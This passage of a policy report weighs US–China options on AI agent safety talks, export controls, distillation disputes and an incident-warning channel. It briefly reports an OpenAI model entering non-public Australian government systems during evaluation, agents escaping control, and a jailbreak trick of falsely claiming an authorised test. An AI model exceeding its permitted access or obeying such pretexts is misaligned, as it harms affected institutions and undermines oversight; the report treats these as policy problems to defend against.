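The two governments could agree to leave spying on each other's officials and armies out of the talks and deal only with accidents and criminals. This follows the 2015 agreement and fits Trump's view that both countries spy. It would also stop the talks from collapsing each time a newspaper reveals another intrusion.

Espionage is hard to separate from sabotage because an intruder who can read a power company's files can often also switch off the power. Washington's main complaint is about Volt Typhoon, which it would be strange to set aside as ordinary espionage. Excluding state operations also leaves out agents that a spy agency launches and then loses control of, and the agency would be very reluctant to admit the loss. The governments could limit this problem by excluding only the theft of information. An agent that damaged anything would then warrant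 a warning, whoever had sent it.

### Protecting named civilian targets

Xiao proposes that the governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activity using AI. Hospitals and water supplies would be obvious candidates for protection. Such a list avoids arguments about motive because it focuses only on what an agent attacks. Both governments' operators would also know which networks to keep their agents away from.

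In 2015 a United Nations expert group that included the United States and China agreed that states should not knowingly damage critical infrastructure in peacetime. American agencies say that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had been inside such infrastructure for years. Entering a network and waiting doesn't damage it, so a new agreement would have to prohibit entry. A military that wants to be ready for war would find that much harder to accept. American bases also draw power from civilian grids, so each side could claim that a protected target was a military one.

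The French attack shows how hard the boundary would be to draw. It also affected the public blood bank, according to 观察者网's *美财长发癫：法国冰箱坏了，找中国去* (2026), a Chinese news site. Any list would include a blood bank, but few negotiators would have thought of supermarket freezers, and the same weakness exposed both. A short list of services, with everything they depend on, would probably work better than a long list of buildings. Even then, the promise would restrain only governments that wanted to keep it, and investigators would still have to find out who had broken it.

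### Sharing only defensive findings

The least demanding option is for the two governments to share what they have learned about stopping attacks, without promising to refrain from any. They could start with flaws that already have fixes, signs that an agent has taken over an account, and tricks that criminals use to get around a model's safeguards. One trick to share early would be falsely claiming to be running an authorised test, since it worked in both 2025 and 2026 and developers in both countries could train their models to resist it.

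Some of this would take very little effort. On 28 October the Ministry of State Security published its own account of the French attack, with advice to use strong passwords and disconnect industrial controls from the internet where possible. American officials give their own companies the same advice. Both governments could translate such notices and send them to each other on the day they appear.

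More useful information is harder to share. If one government explains in detail how its investigators recognised an agent, the agent's owner can learn what to change. The two governments would have to leave out unrepaired flaws, because China's reporting system and America's practice of keeping some flaws for itself give each side good reason to expect the other to misuse them. Even a list of recent attacks would reveal which ones the sender had noticed. Another risk is that officials will exchange only bland advice for years and still describe it as cooperation.

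Sharing defensive findings would not stop a state that intends to attack, but it requires no trust in the other side's promises and can continue while the two governments accuse each other of hacking. They could reasonably start by sharing flaws that have already been repaired and methods that criminals use, with an explicit understanding that spying for information is a separate matter. They could leave agreement on protected targets until each has seen the other respond to a few requests for help.

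## Deciding whether to link safety talks to export controls

The two governments still haven't settled their disagreement from Geneva over whether export controls belong in talks about AI safety. The question has become harder because in 2026 each imposed or drafted controls that apply directly to AI agents.

### What the United States controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which AI products need an export licence, and its main target is chips. An agent that works for hours calls its model far more often than a person chatting does, so a company that runs thousands of agents needs a lot of chips even after training ends.

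Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X are about the best American AI chips that a company in China may buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse such sales, but since 15 January 2026 it has judged them case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule limits a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit is 21,000. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200 is well over the limit, at about 36,000.

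The seller must also show that American customers won't wait longer for chips. It may ship no more than half as many chips to China as it has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export.

Beijing then turned most of the chips away. BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but its records marked them as not shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In August China let ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number under its own licences, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them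 but did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). China wants to depend less on American technology, even though its own companies are short of computing power.

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries' data centres. BIS issued an interim rule to restrict this on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a new section of the export regulations, 744.24, requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, the power of about 760 H200s, to companies based in China or certain other countries. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing the work among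 several buildings. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Bessent runs the Treasury, so Chinese officials who are asked to treat safety and export controls separately can point out that he is in charge of both.

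### The June order on Claude

For less than three weeks in June 2026, the United States also controlled access to two models. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, a related model on general sale. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone.

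The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic had seen the method used to find only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Commerce often sends companies private letters of this kind, but they usually concern particular buyers, such as a Chinese chipmaker. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies. The other is section 744.22(b)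 of the export regulations, which covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found the letter's treatment of remote access especially novel. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export, but in the letter Commerce assumed that it was.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the order on Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. He cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not say that the government had lacked the power to impose the controls. In November BIS also abolished a control on the weights of advanced closed models, which the Biden administration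 had created in its last days and the Trump administration had never enforced. The US therefore has no standing control aimed specifically at AI models, but Commerce could send another letter at any time.

### China's draft list and the sale of Manus

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. It would ban the export of agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also ban the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data.

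The draft exempts anything already public through open-source release or academic papers, so it would not restrict the Chinese open-weight models in use worldwide. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft would cover a restricted model that a Chinese company installs on computers abroad, but not one that foreigners reach through a programming interface. The draft is narrower on that point than the June order on Claude.

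The ministries took comments until 15 November. A consultant quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) said exporters would have to register immediately, even for exports already under way, but control would not usually mean a ban. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned in the same report that Washington might retaliate.

Beijing had already shown how seriously it takes agents. Manus, a maker of general-purpose agents, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with the rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. In April the state planning agency prohibited the purchase under its powers to review foreign investment and told the companies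 to undo it, even though Manus had moved to Singapore.

Neither the Manus decision nor the draft list has much to do with preventing accidents. Chinese ownership does not make an agent safer. The ban on exporting agents that serve power grids or ministries is easier to justify on security grounds, because a foreigner who studied such an agent could learn how to hijack it.

### The charge of distillation

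Besides imposing export controls, Washington complains that Chinese developers copy American models by distilling them. To distil a closed model, a developer opens accounts with the company that runs it, sends the model a very large number of questions and tasks, and trains its own model on the answers. For agents, the most valuable training material is the full record of a task, including the commands the model tried and how it recovered from errors.

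Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. That averages nearly 700 exchanges per account, few enough for one account to look like an ordinary busy customer. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed a memo, NSTM-4, accusing entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The day before, a House committee had approved a bill to create a public list of those responsible and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

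Kratsios also objected to distillation on safety grounds, writing that it lets the copier deliberately "strip security protocols" from the resulting model, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. This is plausible, because someone copying an agent wants examples of it completing tasks and has little reason to collect examples of it refusing. But a model that a developer trains without copying another can also lack safeguards, so a safety rule would work better if it required testing the finished model rather than tracing the source of its training data.

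China first responded the day after the memo, calling the charge "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials spoke of investigations and sanctions. China's commerce ministry replied that Chinese companies had not distilled American models and that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency repeated the charge in a joint advisory. The next day, the ministry called distillation "a normal technical and commercial issue" and accused Washington of wanting a monopoly on computing power, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

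The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, since companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but that doesn't address the complaint about fake accounts. The quarrel matters for the safety talks mainly because it makes American companies nervous about letting any Chinese institution test their models. Like someone distilling a model, a tester sends it many tasks and keeps the answers.

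### The case for keeping controls out of the talks

Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander, and McGuire disagree about much else, but all oppose offering chips in return for safety measures. They expect that a government that agreed to safety measures to get chips would carry them out half-heartedly. It would have the chips within weeks and could keep them, while the safety measures would have to continue for years, mostly inside company laboratories where the other government can't see them.

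Bargaining would also give each side a reason to hide its fears. If Beijing were worried about runaway agents and hoped to get looser export controls in return for containing them, it would do better to seem unconcerned. Sheehan's proposal for working in parallel depends on officials answering detailed questions about their worries, which they would be unwise to do while bargaining.

American negotiators might not be able to deliver the chips anyway. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule by saying that the most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China.

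However, McGuire's plan to tighten export controls until China accepts limits on AI is also a form of linkage, and Beijing would see it as offering no reward.

### The case for linking them

Some supporters of linkage want an exchange, as the Chinese diplomats in Geneva did. Others make the more modest claim that safety talks can't last while one country is trying to hold the other back. Triolo's objection to "sharper competitive denial" is of this kind, as is a Fudan University commentary that interprets the Kratsios memo as the start of a new round of technology controls in the name of distillation.

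Their best practical point is that controls can restrict the people who would do the safety work. In July the Pentagon added Chinese research institutions to a list of foreign institutions it considers a problem. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that such measures undermine cooperation between the two countries' scientists. The objection has merit here, though the ministry says something similar about most American restrictions. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a natural partner for research on agents, but it is on the American trade blacklist, which makes even a technical conversation legally risky.

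China has also broken off useful talks to punish the United States over other disputes. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks and several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Anyone who promises that safety talks will stay separate from other disputes needs to explain why Beijing would treat AI differently.

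### How the talks fared in 2026

The governments kept chips off the agenda in September but continued adding restrictions, so the year offers a rough test of whether talks can go on alongside them.

| Date in 2026 | New control or accusation | What happened in the talks |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | White House accuses Chinese companies of distillation | Three weeks later the presidents agree to a dialogue |
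| July | US officials threaten sanctions; Pentagon adds Chinese institutions to its list | Plans for a first session in September go ahead |
| 8 September | US agencies repeat the charge of distillation | The first session takes place 12 days later, and the warning channel follows that week |
| 16 October | China publishes its draft list | The Shenzhen summit goes ahead |
| 16 November | US restricts rented computing | The presidents discuss AI three days later, but no separate round of the dialogue is confirmed |

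The strongest claim for linkage, that China won't talk about safety under pressure, looks wrong. Beijing agreed to the warning channel within weeks of being accused of industrial-scale theft, and its October draft did not deter Washington either.

But these talks have required very little of either side. Sustained technical work would be a harder test, and if the November round didn't take place, one attempt at it may already have failed. The timing of the rule on rented computing could have contributed, but nobody has shown that it did. Both governments also had a trade truce to protect. That gave Beijing a reason to keep talking, but the reason may not last beyond January.

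Events this year weakened the case for offering China chips in exchange for safety commitments. Washington eased its export rule on Nvidia's H200 chip in January, but Beijing left most of the approved chips outside the mainland, so an offer of more H200s would gain little. China might make a real concession for better chips or the machines that make them, but those are the exports Congress is least willing to allow.

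Washington itself hasn't kept the two subjects entirely separate. In November, Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If Trump was right, the wish for good relations was already influencing export controls, although China had promised nothing on safety in return.

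The United States and China can each ease export controls in return for the other doing the same. In September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms, and China responded with broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Trump and Xi met a few weeks later, and each side suspended its measure for a year. Each could see whether the other had done so and could reimpose its own controls if the other cheated. If one side instead promised to contain its agents better, the other could not see whether it had kept the promise, and the side that made the promise would have no control to reimpose if the other cheated.

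The governments would therefore do best to bargain over chips in the trade talks and keep the safety work separate. They could protect that work with two modest promises. The first is to give each other a few days' private notice of a new AI export control, so that technical staff don't learn of it on arrival at a meeting. Bessent's two jobs would help with this, since he can know when a rule is coming. The second is not to cancel a scheduled safety meeting because of a control. China might break this promise in a serious crisis, but it would have to do so openly.

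### When a safety exchange needs a licence

Export controls can still affect safety work even if the two governments leave them off the agenda, because some of the material that safety experts would want to exchange is technology that one government or the other might control.

| What the experts exchange | American rules | China's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Published tests and papers | No licence | Exempt |
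| Unpublished tests | Licence if the recipient is on the blacklist; otherwise it depends on the content and its use | Depends on whether they reveal a listed technology |
| Use of a model over the internet | Probably no licence, though the June order required one | Exempt |
| Open weights | Generally no licence | Exempt |
| Unpublished technical advice | Licence if the recipient is on the blacklist; otherwise it depends on the subject | Depends on whether it reveals a listed technology |

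Suppose an American university laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence want to compare how easily American and Chinese agents can be hijacked. The American team has published 400 of its 500 test cases. It keeps the other 100 secret because developers could train their agents to pass any test they had seen.

The team can send the 400 published cases to Beijing without a licence, even though the Academy is on the blacklist, because American export rules don't apply to published information. It does need a licence to send the secret cases. The team could avoid needing a licence by publishing them, but then they would no longer show how an agent handles an unfamiliar attack.

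Next the teams have to run the tests. The Chinese model is open-weight, so the Americans can test it themselves. The American model is closed, and the Chinese researchers want to test it over the internet. The old BIS opinions suggest that this is not an export, but a cautious lawyer would also consider the June order. The company may refuse access anyway, as Anthropic does not serve Chinese-controlled companies. The simplest solution is for the Americans to run the tests on both models and include attacks that the Chinese team sends after its lawyers have checked them against the draft list.

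Suppose one Chinese attack succeeds against the American agent 60 times out of 100, and the Academy's researchers ask why. An American engineer could explain which part of the training failed and how to correct it. This would be the most useful conversation in the project, but it would probably need a licence, because the engineer would be giving unpublished technical knowledge to a blacklisted institution. The American government aims to settle applications within 90 days, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The Chinese researchers would have a similar problem if the best comparison were an agent they had built for a power company, because the October draft would not let them export its technology at all.

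Fear of distillation shouldn't prevent a project of this size. If the teams ran each of the 100 secret cases ten times, with 30 exchanges with the model per run, the full records would contain 30,000 exchanges, less than 0.2% of the number Anthropic says the three Chinese companies collected. The records could still reveal something valuable about how the American agent works, so the teams might share only the scores and a few failures.

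Each government could solve most of the licensing problem alone by issuing a standing permission for defined safety work. The permission would name the institutions and kinds of material covered, and exclude model weights and unpublished attacks on real software. BIS has issued a similar permission before. In 2020 it found that companies were avoiding technical standards meetings because Huawei, which is blacklisted, also attended. It allowed them to share certain technology with Huawei there without a licence, and in 2022 it extended the permission to other blacklisted companies. If the two teams developed their hijacking test through a recognised standards body and meant to publish the method, part of their work might already qualify for this permission.

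## Building a channel for warning each other of incidents

The incident channel is the most practical promise the two governments have made to each other, though so far it consists of one sentence in each government's text. They would use it in the hours after an agent has escaped or an attack has begun, when there is no time to apply for a licence or wait for the next summit.

### What the governments have published

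The White House and China's State Council each devoted three sentences to AI in September, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reprints them side by side.

| Subject | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Its purpose | Exchanging views on the risks and benefits of SI | The same, for AI |
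| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | They agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | They agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The Americans describe the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese describe an agreement to create it. The two texts describe the channel in the same way except for its name, and in both it has yet to be set up. Neither text contains the words "serious", "warn" or "hotline". A "communication channel" could be a phone line staffed day and night or an email address checked once a week.

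According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States proposed on 20 September that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. By the end of that week, the texts included a channel but no duty to notify and no threshold for which incidents qualified. Beijing may have refused the stronger version, or the drafters may have run out of time.

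Bessent restored some of it in his speech of 10 November, when he spoke of a direct channel for alerting each other to "serious incidents", The Straits Times reported. According to EconoTimes, each government would swiftly report serious incidents involving its own models. That would work badly if a gang in Manila downloaded an open-weight Chinese model, because Beijing would know no more about the gang than Washington would.

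As of 17 November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents should be reported, or what either side should do after an alert. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview on 20 November, after the Shenzhen summit, doesn't mention the channel. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel is working.

Military incidents may go through a different channel. The two armed forces agreed in September to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). An official dealing with a runaway military agent might therefore have a choice of two channels, or each side might expect the official to use a different one.

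### What happened when governments used earlier lines

During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. The American and Soviet governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. Each side sent typed messages in its own language by teleprinter, because the designers feared that leaders speaking aloud would say something careless and that interpreters would make it worse. Operators tested the link every hour, often with passages from literature.

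The first real use came in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going to investigate, so that the Soviet navy would not take them for an attack on Egypt. An AI channel would serve much the same purpose, letting one government explain suspicious activity before the other settles on its own explanation. But governments can also send false explanations over such a line. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, and received a reply that he considered untrue.

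The nuclear risk reduction centres do more routine work and have probably been more useful. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create them in 1987 and opened them the next year, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. Their staff work around the clock, exchanging notices in standard formats about events such as missile tests. Under the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, they exchanged more than 25,000 notices in about twelve years. When Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, it stopped sending those notices but said it would still announce missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

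In June 2013 Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed that the centres would also carry notices about cyber incidents. They added a telephone line between the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and a senior official of Russia's Security Council. On 31 October 2016, a week before the American election, the White House sent a warning through the centres about the hacking of election systems. The equipment worked and Moscow replied, reportedly without much substance. Washington already believed that the Russian government was behind the hacking, and a warning line is of limited use when the side sending the warning believes the other side caused the incident.

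American officials calling China have often been unable to reach anyone. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. After the collision, the American ambassador telephoned Chinese officials for hours, but nobody answered.

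The US and Chinese militaries agreed on a dedicated telephone link in 2008, but China declined the US Defense Secretary's call about the Chinese balloon in 2023. Its defence ministry later said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for talking. Outside observers usually give two reasons why China refuses such calls: Chinese officials can't say anything in a crisis until the leadership has settled its position, and some Chinese strategists think a dependable line would encourage the Americans to take more risks near China's coast.

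China sends notices when it has prepared them in advance. In September 2024 it told the United States that it would fire a long-range missile into the Pacific, and the Pentagon welcomed the message. Sending this kind of notice doesn't require an urgent decision. The AI channel is more likely to work if the first message is just as routine, so that a duty officer can send or acknowledge it without asking a minister.

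### Proposals for the new line

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) describes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary and non-binding step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and so less likely to enter a conflict by accident. It would not slow either country's AI work or change the balance between them, and it has no enforcement or verification. She therefore thinks it should be judged by whether it lowers the risk of accidental escalation, not by the standards of arms control.

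Lonergan draws on the Cold War for guidance but warns that both the politics and the technology are different now. Each military expects AI to bring large advantages in gathering intelligence, choosing targets and commanding forces, but also fears what the same systems could set off. China acknowledged in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". Lonergan adds that Beijing sees AI as a matter of the Communist Party's security as well as the country's. That could make it hard for the two governments to agree on what counts as an incident. If an agent flooded Chinese social media with banned political material, Beijing might consider it a grave incident while Washington might not consider it an incident at all.

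Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian non-profit, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before they need an emergency line. The institute also has a project to develop the equipment, called CATALINK, which was originally intended for nuclear crises. It would give leaders a simple device for sending messages over a network built to keep working when ordinary ones fail. The design would be open, so any government could inspect it for hidden access.

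The equipment would help if an agent had disrupted the usual networks or was reading a ministry's email. But in 1999, 2001 and 2023 the telephones worked, and people chose not to answer them. The advice about habit addresses that problem more directly, because an officer who has exchanged dozens of routine notices with the same desk in Beijing has some reason to expect a reply to the next one.

Godek and Elmgren describe what such a habit might consist of. Their standing dialogue would have four functions:

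- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- exchanging routine information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
- consulting afterwards and reviewing what happened

Only the third is an emergency line. A coordinating group under appointed representatives would oversee subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity staff, and the governments would introduce the parts in phases. Military incidents in the physical world, such as those involving drones, would go through the existing defence channels, including the 2008 telephone link, which would at least settle who contacts whom.

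The review is the part most likely to meet resistance in Washington. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He might see Chinese officials questioning an American laboratory about its mistakes as the start of that drift. The other three functions are easier to defend as an exchange of information.

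### What should trigger a message

A case from June 2026 shows how much depends on the wording. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, EconoTimes reported. Had the service been Chinese, this would have been an "AI incident" under the September texts, but probably not the national security event that the American proposal required. Under Bessent's wording, whether it qualified would depend on what "serious" means, which a duty officer shouldn't have to decide alone.

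Officers can apply a trigger more easily if it depends on facts they have early. The amount of damage is usually unknown for days, but within hours a company can often tell whether its agent is on someone else's computers without permission, whether the agent or anything it installed there is still running, and whether the computers belong to an organization like a hospital or a power company. A yes to the first question and at least one of the others would be a reasonable trigger for an urgent message.

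Any trigger for a warning will catch some harmless events and miss some serious ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one government hears of 1,000 suspicious events a year involving agents and foreign computers, and that five of them are serious. A loose trigger flags 80% of the serious events and 2% of the others, while a strict one flags 60% and 0.2%.

| | Loose screen | Strict screen |
|---|---|---|
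| Serious events caught, out of 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Harmless events flagged, out of 995 | about 20 | about 2 |
| Alerts sent in a year | about 24 | about 5 |
| Share of alerts that are real | about 17% | about 60% |

Five out of six of the loose screen's alerts are false, because harmless events are so much more common than serious ones. The strict screen raises 18 fewer false alarms a year but misses one more serious incident. If the only harm from false alarms is the time spent checking them, the loose screen is better whenever one missed incident does more harm than 18 false alarms, as it surely does for a hospital network.

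However, false alarms also teach people to ignore alerts. If the receiving government acts on every alert from the strict screen, it deals with three serious incidents a year. To match that with the loose screen, it would have to act on at least three of the four real alerts. An officer who has seen five false alarms for every real alert may well act on fewer.

The governments could use both screens. The five or so alerts that pass the strict screen would go out as urgent calls, and the other 19 as routine notices for someone to read the next morning. One serious incident a year would then arrive late, as a routine notice, whereas the strict screen alone would miss it. The Moscow hotline and the nuclear centres separate urgent and routine messages in a similar way, and the routine notices would get the two sides used to talking. Because serious incidents are so few, the two sides would need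 several years of results to tell whether they had set the screens well.

### Who sends and who receives

In January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but nobody had passed the notice to the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. The crews took the rocket for a possible American missile, and aides brought President Yeltsin the case used to authorise a nuclear strike. He waited, and the rocket fell into the sea.

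It isn't obvious which Chinese office should receive a warning. Besides the foreign ministry, the 2024 talks involved the science ministry, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the industry ministry, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A hospital also answers to the health authorities and the police. A warning sent to the diplomats might pass through several of these bodies before it reached anyone who could shut down a server. Responsibility is similarly divided on the American side.

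Each government needs one desk with a list of whom to call next, staffed at all hours by career officials who will still be there after an election. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's security centre similarly asks for designated contact points, incident classes and emergency procedures. He told Lim and Kok that the two sides don't need strategic trust before setting up such a mechanism, only an admission that both are vulnerable.

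The desks will depend on companies, since they run the agents. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out in the same report that the plan leaves out private companies. The Americans intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, according to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites, but the published texts include no such arrangement.

The two countries' existing rules also set very different deadlines for reporting incidents. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report a significant cyber incident within an hour, and most other network operators within four. California's law on frontier AI gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the report goes to a state office rather than to Washington. If an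 American agent broke into a Chinese network, Beijing could easily know of the intrusion days before the American desk did, so the channel should let each side ask the other about incidents as well as warn of them.

### What a message contains, and how fast it goes

The first message has to help the people at the damaged site, and it doesn't need to explain how the accident happened. Useful contents would be:

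- the time and place of the intrusion, as far as the sender knows
- the model involved, and whether it is still running
- the internet addresses and account names the agent has used, and any programs it has left behind
- what the sender has done to stop it
- what the sender doesn't know yet
- the name and number of an engineer who can answer questions

The addresses and account names also make the claim of an accident easier to believe. The message can leave out the model's weights, the full record of the break-in and any unrepaired software flaw that the victim doesn't need to know about. If the agent came in through such a flaw, the sender has to decide whether to disclose it. The hospital may need the details to fix the flaw, but under China's reporting rules, they could reach the Ministry of State Security within days.

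Each side should send a short message within an hour of its desk learning that an incident meets the trigger, and a fuller one within a day, because a warning that waits for a complete account would come too late to be useful. The agreement should let either side correct the first message without penalty, because officials who fear that an early mistake will count against them will wait until they are sure. The receiver should acknowledge the message within minutes. The acknowledgement should mean only that someone has read the message, so that nobody in Beijing needs permission to send it.

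### Secrecy, and what the receiver may not do

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union encrypted their hotline with one-time tapes, long strips of random characters that the operators used once and destroyed. Each country delivered its own tapes through its embassy in the other. The method was very secure, and it was so well known that neither government had to reveal its secret ciphers to use it. For the same reason, the AI channel could use published commercial encryption.

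Forged messages may now be the greater danger. A criminal can clone an official's voice from a few recordings, and an AI agent inside a ministry's network could write a convincing alert. A false warning that an American AI agent was about to cut the power in Shanghai might cause the kind of crisis the channel is meant to prevent. The desks that run the channel should use separate equipment that no AI agent can reach, confirm each urgent message over a second route, and test both routes every day.

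A government will also send less if it expects the other to use its messages against it. The receiver could promise not to:

- treat a warning as proof of guilt, or as grounds for sanctions
- publish it, or pass it to another country, without asking
- give the technical details to its spies or its own AI companies
- attack the machines named in it

These promises are worth having, but a sender can rely on some much more than others. Washington would see at once if Beijing published a message, though it would probably never learn if Beijing gave a copy to the Ministry of State Security. Beijing would have the same worry about the NSA. When Johnson told Kosygin about the *Liberty*, Kosygin passed the news to Egypt's president, which helped in that case. A sensible sender will write each message on the assumption that others will read it.

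### Why a government might stay silent

Governments find it embarrassing to admit that a national champion has lost control of its product, and they have kept quiet about much more serious accidents. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation.

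A company that reports an incident creates evidence that could be used against it. The people or organizations harmed could sue, prosecutors could investigate, and foreign customers might leave. The company's lawyers will advise it to say as little as possible, and the government can't pass on what the company hasn't told it. American aviation found a partial solution in the 1970s. Pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, which doesn't run the reporting system itself. Congress could give similar protection to AI companies that report early, but it would have to keep the protection narrow enough that careless developers couldn't avoid liability just by reporting.

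Intelligence agencies have their own reasons not to warn the other country. An American agency might learn of a runaway agent in a Chinese ministry only because it was spying on the same network, and a warning would reveal that. The agent may have used a flaw that the agency was saving for its own use. Some officials would also want to see how Chinese defenders respond. Chinese agencies have the same reasons not to warn the United States. Tsinghua CISS warns that rivals could easily misread a cyber incident involving AI as intentional escalation, and this becomes more likely when an agency sees the incident and says nothing.

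A government has more reason to report an incident if hiding it is likely to fail. Suppose that admitting an incident causes 1 unit of embarrassment and being caught hiding it causes 5 (again, invented numbers). Hiding it then causes less embarrassment on average only if the chance of discovery is below 20%. The chance is probably higher than that for most serious incidents, because a runaway agent leaves traces in the victim's records and in the company's, and at least some employees know about it. It may be lower when a spy agency has lost control of an agent, so governments are unlikely to report many of those incidents through the channel.

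### The first 24 hours of a fictional incident

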